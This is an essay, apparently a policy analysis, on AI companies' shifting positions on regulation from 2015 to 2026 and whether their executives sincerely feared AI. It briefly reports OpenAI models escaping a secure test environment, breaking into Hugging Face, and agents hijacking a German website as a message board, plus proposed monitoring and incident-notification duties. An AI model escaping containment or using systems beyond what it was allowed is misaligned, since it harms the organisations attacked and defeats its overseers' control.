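OpenAI still opposed compulsory approval of new models in June 2026. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing people familiar with Altman's message, that he was urging lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal permission before a release. He wanted them to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and more scientists who understood cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government would then learn more about each model without gaining the power to block its release. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to let the government test their models for up to 30 days before release, but they could decline.

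The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected to overriding state laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

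OpenAI liked the draft better. In July, Lehane (2026) called it a "productive step forward" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He said the law should require the most capable developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents, maintain strong security and protect whistleblowers. He also praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws, but warned the states against "mission creep", meaning they should leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts. In March 2025 OpenAI had offered only voluntary cooperation in exchange for a single national policy, but by July 2026 it was willing to accept binding audits.

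Later in July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In August the company said that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to launch sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and paused some internal work until it had better security.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked California to make SB 53 stricter, though it had lobbied against the bill the year before. Under the existing law, a company usually has 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI also wanted the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing, the stages at which its own models had escaped, and to strengthen security around that work. It said such safeguards had already caused it "great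 cost and delays to frontier research".

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before the end of the session. Lehane proposed common tests, independent assessment, security requirements and a duty to monitor models for behaviour their developers did not intend. If a model broke into another organisation's systems, the developer would have to tell the victim promptly in writing. He also wanted governments to agree on safety levels that would determine when development should slow or stop.

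This last rule might have embarrassed OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that the company's agents had hijacked a German website that spring and used it as a message board. OpenAI's officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. A legal duty to notify victims would have prevented them from keeping similar incidents to themselves.

Along with the national proposal, OpenAI endorsed four California bills on independent assessment, standards for auditors, the screening of gene synthesis orders and chatbots used by children. Lehane acknowledged that the company had not endorsed some of them before and wrote that it was supporting them after "the recent jump in capabilities". He was less frank about SB 53, listing it among the laws OpenAI "has supported" without mentioning the 2025 letter.

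Six days later Lehane backed a provision of Congress's bipartisan FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits of the largest developers' models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. Altman had recommended such audits to Kennedy in 2023, more than three years before OpenAI supported them in a federal bill, and the company endorsed only parts of that bill.

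### Would these rules protect the incumbents?

Critics responded to the 2026 proposals much as they had to licensing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company called AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new monitoring duties would raise costs for "smaller upstarts" and could shield OpenAI from competition. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and that both could be true. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that well-funded frontier developers already did everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to "build a department" to do the same.

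In response, OpenAI's Lehane wanted the frontier safety requirements to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. They would exempt start-ups and researchers working far from the frontier, and would not be used to restrict open-weight models. SB 53 already partly limits its scope this way through a revenue threshold. The law would have affected Kimura's small companies only if legislators later lowered that threshold.

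Newer developers approaching the frontier would have the most to lose, as under the 2023 licence, because they would have to build monitoring systems that OpenAI had already paid for. But OpenAI's list also includes outside auditors and compulsory reports on the kind of incident that had just damaged its reputation, which are odd requests if it only wants to hurt competitors.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI had asked Congress to require a safety evaluation before release. Lehane described such an evaluation only as a step OpenAI had introduced for Astra, before wider use inside the company. He also did not ask for licensing or for a federal agency that could block a model's release. Since 2025, OpenAI had moved from supporting voluntary rules to supporting mandatory ones, but it had not returned to the most demanding part of Altman's 2023 plan.

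### What the other companies wanted in 2026

In his essay of 12 September, Anthropic's Amodei asked for audits and for government help in setting "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops so that they could watch its safety work. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei thought countries could most easily agree to ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected agreement on testing before release to be harder, and agreement on a speed limit for AI that improves itself to be harder still.

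Google's position is less clear. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed that development should slow down. Lehane had also praised a paper by Hassabis on international standards in July. But agreeing with an essay is easier than endorsing a bill, and Google did not match OpenAI's list of state laws.

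Mark Zuckerberg openly disagreed with calls for a coordinated approach, saying each company was responsible for making its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta's position had been fairly consistent since 2023, when it signed the White House pledges but warned against early regulation.

Despite this apparent agreement among three of the four companies, there was a dispute over an actual bill. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they thought the result might let the industry police itself. OpenAI had said it would accept an imperfect law if it improved safety. Anthropic may have been sceptical because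 it wanted stronger rules, but a company that preferred no law at all could also have objected that the bill was too weak.

On 29 September, President Trump, Amodei, Brockman, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed another voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) does not list Microsoft among the signers. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text stated that it might "make sense to codify these steps" over time.

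Less than three weeks before the accord, OpenAI had written that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Signing the accord was consistent with this, because Lehane had said that industry standards should complement mandatory rules. But Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and promised the same day that he would not restrict AI development. The accord gave him an alternative to legislation, whatever the signers intended. Amodei told reporters there that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

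### Which cases tell the explanations apart?

The table summarises the main disputes. A dash means that the company was not prominent in that one.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for general-purpose models in the EU, 2022–23 | Against | – | Against | – | Against |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Against | Mildly in favour, once amended | Against | Against | – |
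| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Had asked for federal pre-emption | Against the ban | Lobbied for the ban | Lobbied for the ban | Lobbied for the ban |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Wanted other agreements to count as compliance | In favour | – | – | – |
| Mandatory federal rules, September 2026 | In favour | In favour | – | – | – |
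| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | – |

A company can oppose one bill and want another, so no single row of the table shows whether it wanted binding rules. Meta objected to SB 1047 over liability for open-weight models, and a different bill might have addressed that. A company can also change its position for good reasons, such as new evidence, or because its leadership or the government changes. Some of the cases help rule out explanations.

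OpenAI and Anthropic are the best pair to compare because in 2025 they sold similar products to similar customers, under the same president and the same laws. OpenAI asked for voluntary rules and a way around California's requirements, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and opposed the ban on state laws. Neither the political climate nor OpenAI's line of business can therefore fully explain its position. The difference must come from what the two companies' leaders believed or from the reputations they were trying to build. Anthropic had presented itself as the more careful company since its founding, so supporting SB 53 was good for its image and consistent with its warnings.

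New staff cannot explain OpenAI's change of position between 2025 and 2026, because Lehane presented the voluntary plan of March 2025 and wrote the letter to Newsom and both of the 2026 statements. The White House had not become friendlier to regulation either. But OpenAI's models had become much more capable and had attacked another company, which fits OpenAI's own explanation that it reconsidered because of the evidence.

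But the same incidents also made a strict law more likely, and a company worried about that would have had reason to propose a milder one first. OpenAI was being sued over its safety claims and, as Reuters noted, was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had started to accept binding audits before it disclosed the breach, which suggests the breach sped up a change already under way. The timing alone cannot show whether OpenAI was more worried about its models or about what Congress might pass.

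New evidence explains the change of position on licensing least well. In 2023 Altman wanted licences for models more capable than GPT-4, especially as AI approached human-level ability. By June 2026 OpenAI had far more capable models, and the government had a testing centre that it had lacked in 2023. By his original reasoning, the argument for licensing had become stronger and the practical obstacles smaller, yet he was asking Congress to reject it. He may have sincerely concluded that an approval process would be too slow or would help China. But he changed his position after it began to look as though a licence would apply to OpenAI's next product.

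## Did the executives believe their own warnings?

Altman's warnings to the Senate were similar to ones he had been giving since before OpenAI existed. He turned against licensing at about the time a licence might have applied to OpenAI's next model, but that doesn't show that he never believed the warnings. The heads of some rival companies had also worried about AI for years before they had much to sell.

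### Altman's essays of 2015

Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (March 2015) reported that Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises start-ups, wanted governments to regulate AI. He had just written two blog posts about "superhuman machine intelligence", and he co-founded OpenAI nine months later. OpenAI later used the term "superintelligence" for roughly the same idea.

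In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman wrote that developing machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine might kill people without being hostile, by using up resources they needed while it pursued an unrelated goal. He compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill.

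Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 2* proposed a new agency to which companies would regularly show what their systems could do, without having to reveal how the systems worked. Past "a certain checkpoint", the government could make developers keep their computers off all networks, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors. The agency, the threshold and the outside review all reappeared in the plan he gave Senator Kennedy eight years later, which added a licence.

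The Algorithmic Bridge newsletter's *Superintelligence* concluded from this consistency that Altman was sincere. The posts are good evidence because Altman could not have written them to sell ChatGPT. But he still had interests of his own. He wanted governments to fund groups that followed the rules, especially those doing safety research, and within three months he proposed an AI laboratory to Elon Musk.

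Altman's view of how regulation would affect American companies has changed more than his view of AI's danger. In 2015 he did not think "a little bit of regulation" would make those companies lose their lead. By 2023 he was running one of the companies that a new agency would regulate, and he warned senators that such an agency might let China overtake American companies.

### Early warnings at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

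Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. The next year, in a written interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He said the chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. DeepMind was then a small research company with no product to promote.

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, which was unusual. Google never publicly named the board's members, so outsiders can't tell whether it restrained anyone. Hassabis also signed a 2015 open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial. In an interview that TIME published in January 2023, he advised against "moving fast and breaking things".

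OpenAI published a charter in April 2018, two years before it began selling access to its models. The charter declared that the organisation's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Musk's lawyer later put this line to Greg Brockman in court. The charter also promised that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. Few companies would promise that for publicity. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects qualified, and it seems never to have used the clause.

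Dario Amodei read drafts of Altman's 2015 posts, and Altman thanked him "especially". The next year Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. He then helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 before leaving with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. In 2026 he said he had left because he doubted OpenAI's approach to responsible development and wanted to follow his own principles, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

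Amodei's early safety research is hard to explain as advertising for Anthropic. Founding the company is more ambiguous evidence of his beliefs, because it added another competitor to the race that he said worried him. The founding of OpenAI is ambiguous too, as Altman and Musk started it partly because they did not want Google to build the first general AI.

### The statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the Senate hearing, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

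Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Legg signed, as did OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. So did many academics, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, also signed. He had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun of Meta, who did not sign.

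Bengio and Russell had no frontier model to sell, so the companies cannot have invented the fear just to promote their own models. That makes it more plausible that the executives shared the fear, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the statement they signed did not call for a law, a pause or any change in what the companies were building. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all declined to sign the March letter, which called for a six-month pause in their most important work.

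### Why a warning might not be sincere

Warning people about a product can also advertise it. If a company says that its future models might take over the world, investors may conclude that its next model will be capable enough to do office work. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse, and several researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

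The 2023 warnings were mostly about models that did not exist yet, so they suggested that the technology had great potential without giving anybody a reason to stop using ChatGPT. A car maker that warned of its cars exploding, by contrast, would lose customers at once. But the AI warnings also drew closer scrutiny from officials, insurers and plaintiffs, which companies would not normally seek through advertising. Nobody seems to have measured whether the warnings brought in any money.

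Others objected that distant dangers drew attention away from present ones. When the March letter came out, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two of their co-authors on an influential paper about language models replied that people should worry about what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data without permission. Talking about future extinction does leave less time in a hearing for subjects such as copyright, and Altman was vaguer about OpenAI's current duties than about its future ones. However, the distraction could be convenient for a company even if its chief executive really was worried about extinction.

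The executives' warnings are also less convincing because their companies did not keep all the promises that went with them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits. OpenAI had also made a promise about its computing power two weeks before the White House signing.

### The pledge of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

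On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. Sutskever and Jan Leike, another OpenAI researcher, would lead it. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems, and OpenAI promised them 20% of "the compute we've secured to date".

The wording of the pledge allows much less than a fifth of all OpenAI's computing, which is what many people took it to mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023. The team would get 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2025, the team's 5 units would be 1% of that year's total.

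Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI did not deliver even this. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that its computing budget never came close to 20% and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. They also said nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20%. These sources were anonymous, but Leike gave a similar account under his own name when he resigned that month. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

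OpenAI may still have meant the promise when it made it. Demand for ChatGPT was growing fast and chips were scarce, so giving chips to the team may have left fewer for customers. But if managers really expected superintelligence within ten years, as Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had written in May, they should have been more reluctant to cut this research than any other. Sutskever and Leike apparently believed in the research enough to leave, while the people who allocated the chips either believed in it less or gave other things priority.

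### How costly were the acts of 2023?

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was also on OpenAI's board. *Decoding Intentions* argues that to show they mean what they say about AI, governments and companies should take steps they can't reverse without losing money, reputation or political support.

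CSET distinguishes four ways to do this:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are included from the start, such as the cost of building a facility to test models.
- **Installment costs** fall due later and go on falling due, as with continued inspections.
- **Reducible costs** come at the start, but the company can earn them back over time, for instance by investing in models that are easier to understand.

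An act is a costly signal of an intention if someone without that intention would not make the sacrifice it requires. Suppose an act earns any company 3 units of goodwill, and a company that cares about safety values the result at another 4. If the act requires giving up 1 unit, companies will do it whether or not they care about safety, and outsiders learn nothing. If it requires 5, only the company that cares will do it, and if it requires 8, neither will. The act is informative only if the sacrifice is between 3 and 7 units.

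The vague wording of the White House commitments did little to constrain the companies that signed them. A company with no interest in safety could have signed too, so the signatures are very weak evidence of what the executives believed.

OpenAI's computing pledge was more specific. Announcing it took little, but keeping it would have meant repeatedly giving the team chips that OpenAI could have used for products. By Fortune's account, the company mostly did not provide them. The number did constrain OpenAI a little, since journalists could hold it to 20% in a way that they could not have held it to "substantial resources".

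Anthropic gave up the most of the three. It had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back until March 2023. Amodei said in a podcast that the company was "worried that it would kick off an arms race", according to NDTV. He also said that the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, Tech Newsday reported. CSET treated the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic kept giving up revenue that it could not recover later.

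This example is still open to doubt. A young company might have hesitated to release a chatbot for other reasons, such as a shortage of staff or computers. Nobody at Anthropic could have known in 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so the delay seemed a smaller sacrifice then than it does now. Some observers also suspect that word of Claude reached OpenAI and made it hurry. If so, the delay did not prevent a race, though that would not make the decision any less sincere.

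Toner and her co-authors at CSET were less impressed by OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card, the report on the model's risks that Altman later sent to Kennedy. Researchers liked it, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier without anything so detailed, and people trying to judge the company's intentions had seen that launch first. Competitors had rushed to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to get products through its safety and ethics reviews faster.

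CSET also lists licensing and registration requirements among sunk costs. A developer that has to get a licence pays for it regardless of its intentions. Altman incurred no such cost by asking for licensing.

### What Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley said about Altman

Altman complained to Toner about the CSET report, according to the New York Times. He thought it criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic, and that this was harmful when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner later said that he then tried to get her off the board by telling other directors untrue things.

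On 17 November 2023, less than a month after the report came out, the board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Employees and investors protested, and he was back within five days. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

In May 2024 Toner explained the decision in a podcast. She said Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well the processes were working. She also said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies, while saying he had no financial interest in OpenAI. The company replied that the fund was in his name only for convenience and that he did not profit from it.

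Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist the same month that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to regulate AI companies. Their opinion carries some weight because they had taken part in an attempt at self-governance, but they had also lost a fight with Altman and had reason to justify their actions. A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review Altman's dismissal found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about the safety of the company's products. This does not really contradict Toner, who complained that Altman kept the board from judging questions like product safety.

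Her criticism means that Altman's word should count for less, so the case for his sincerity has to rest more on what he did or wrote before 2023. It doesn't show whether he feared AI, because someone can be afraid of a technology and still mislead colleagues who might slow him down, particularly if he thinks he will handle it better than they would.

### What emerged at the Musk v. Altman trial

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had persuaded him to give $38 million to a charity and then turned it into a business. He wanted about $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's non-profit and both men removed from their jobs, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the plans for a business, had wanted to control it himself and was now trying to damage a competitor.

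The trial, held in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, was not about how dangerous AI is. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the risk of extinction was outside the case. When Musk testified that in the worst case AI would kill everyone, she told him not to make such statements again.

The private documents mostly support the view that the founders took the danger seriously. In October 2015 Altman suggested a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). A month later he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent for technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity." Neither message was meant for customers or officials. But Altman was writing to Musk, who openly feared AI and whom he had asked for $100 million, so he still had a motive to sound concerned.

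Two other emails from 2015, included in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection of the court documents on LessWrong, are about regulation. On 25 May, Altman told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a laboratory for this purpose, which he said would obviously comply with, or "aggressively support", all regulation.

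On 24 June he returned to the letter calling for regulation. He wanted to wait until the laboratory was under way, then publish it with a message that he had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Altman was thinking about how the letter would look, and he evidently thought it would work better coming from someone who was building AI. A sceptic can read this as public relations, but a person who wanted the letter to succeed would do the same, and Altman had already called for regulation in public that March. He did not mention keeping out competitors or avoiding a stricter law. The two emails are the clearest private evidence of how he thought about regulation, but he wrote them when he had no laboratory, product or investors, so they can't show why OpenAI asked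 for licensing in 2023.

The emails also show that OpenAI's leaders gave the public one reason for openness while discussing another among themselves. In January 2016 an acquaintance of Musk's, whose name is blacked out, warned him that publishing AI research openly might be dangerous. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, at least "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." In this case OpenAI's leaders worried more about safety in private than their public enthusiasm for openness suggested.

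In September 2017, two of Altman's co-founders, Brockman and Sutskever, asked him in an email whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* highlighted the passage when OpenAI published the email in 2024. If his co-founders were unsure of his motives after working with him for almost two years, an outsider reading his Senate testimony should probably not be confident that he was sincere or that he wasn't.

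Witnesses at the trial also disagreed about Altman. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, RTÉ reported. Former directors criticised Altman's honesty and integrity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). A month earlier, the New Yorker had published an investigation that portrayed him as a chronic liar, according to Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026).

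Altman denied trying to deceive the board and called the dispute a misunderstanding. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth, Altman answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a member of OpenAI's board, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety. He said about 200 people worked on safety there. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he could not speak about the 2023 pledges or the superalignment team.

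The best evidence of early belief may be a trophy that Amodei gave a colleague at OpenAI. In February 2018 Musk told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving to pursue AGI elsewhere. Josh Achiam, a researcher, objected that racing towards it would be reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Achiam testified that Amodei gave him a golden donkey trophy with the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety", according to KTVU. OpenAI was selling nothing at the time, and nobody expected the public to hear of the gift. Achiam testified for OpenAI and had a stake of more than $50 million in the company, but the story would be a strange thing to make up, and it also reflects well on a competitor.

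On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman had been honest or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

### Belief and motive

Whether Altman believed AI was dangerous is a separate question from why he asked for licensing. A doctor who owns a pharmacy, for example, may sincerely think a patient needs a drug and also prescribe it more readily because he profits from the sale.

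Brockman's case shows how easily concern about AI and a financial interest in it can coexist. In his private journal in 2017, he considered how a for-profit OpenAI could bring him a billion dollars. In May 2023 he co-wrote the proposal for an international authority to inspect projects like his own. At the trial, Musk's lawyer put Brockman's stake in OpenAI at about $30 billion. None of this shows that he was insincere about the proposal. Musk warned for years that AI might destroy humanity, then founded xAI, and agreed in court that it created the same kind of safety risk as other for-profit AI companies.

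To justify building something so dangerous, the executives had to believe that AI might cause a catastrophe, that nobody could stop its development, and that the world would be safer if they got there first. Many academics shared the first belief, but the other two were more convenient, because they allowed the executives to do what they already wanted to do. Altman held both by May 2015, and in 2023 he and his co-authors at OpenAI still wrote that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might require a global surveillance system. A commenter on the *OpenAI email archives* suggested that people like the founders were not lying, but had talked themselves into beliefs that suited them. That seems quite likely, and it would be very hard to detect, because such a person would be sincere.

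A company may also act without a single motive, because several people make its decisions. For example, suppose three managers have to approve a safety pledge, and all three do. The head of research wants it because she fears an accident, the head of policy because it will please the White House, and the head of finance because it costs almost nothing. If the head of research leaves, the company may still sign the next cheap pledge but refuse an expensive one.

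Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where Sutskever and Leike were among the leaders in 2023 but had left a year later. Staff may also care more than their employers do. Slowing AI development would go against the companies' business goals, as CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* (2026) pointed out, but many of their staff signed the July 2026 letter asking for the option to slow down. Amodei signed it too, so Anthropic's chief executive and some of its staff were asking for the same thing.

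Some kinds of evidence could still separate these cases.

| Evidence | If fear of AI drove the decision | If they feared AI but acted for gain | If they did not fear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal notes on the decisions of 2023 | Mostly about which dangers a rule would reduce | Mostly about rivals, customers and officials | Mostly about how the warnings would sound |
| What executives told people who could do nothing for them | The same warnings | The same warnings | Different from what they said in public |
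| A rule that reduces danger but delays their own product | They support it | They oppose or weaken it | They oppose or weaken it |
| Spending on safety that outsiders cannot see | High, even when chips are scarce | Low when it competes with products | Low |

Only private statements would reliably tell the last two columns apart. The messages from 2015 and 2016 are evidence that OpenAI's founders felt at least some fear. They are much weaker evidence of what drove the company's decisions in 2023, and almost no internal records of those decisions are public. The successive drafts of the White House commitments would probably help most, because a copy showing each company's changes would show which promises that company had offered and which it had asked to remove.
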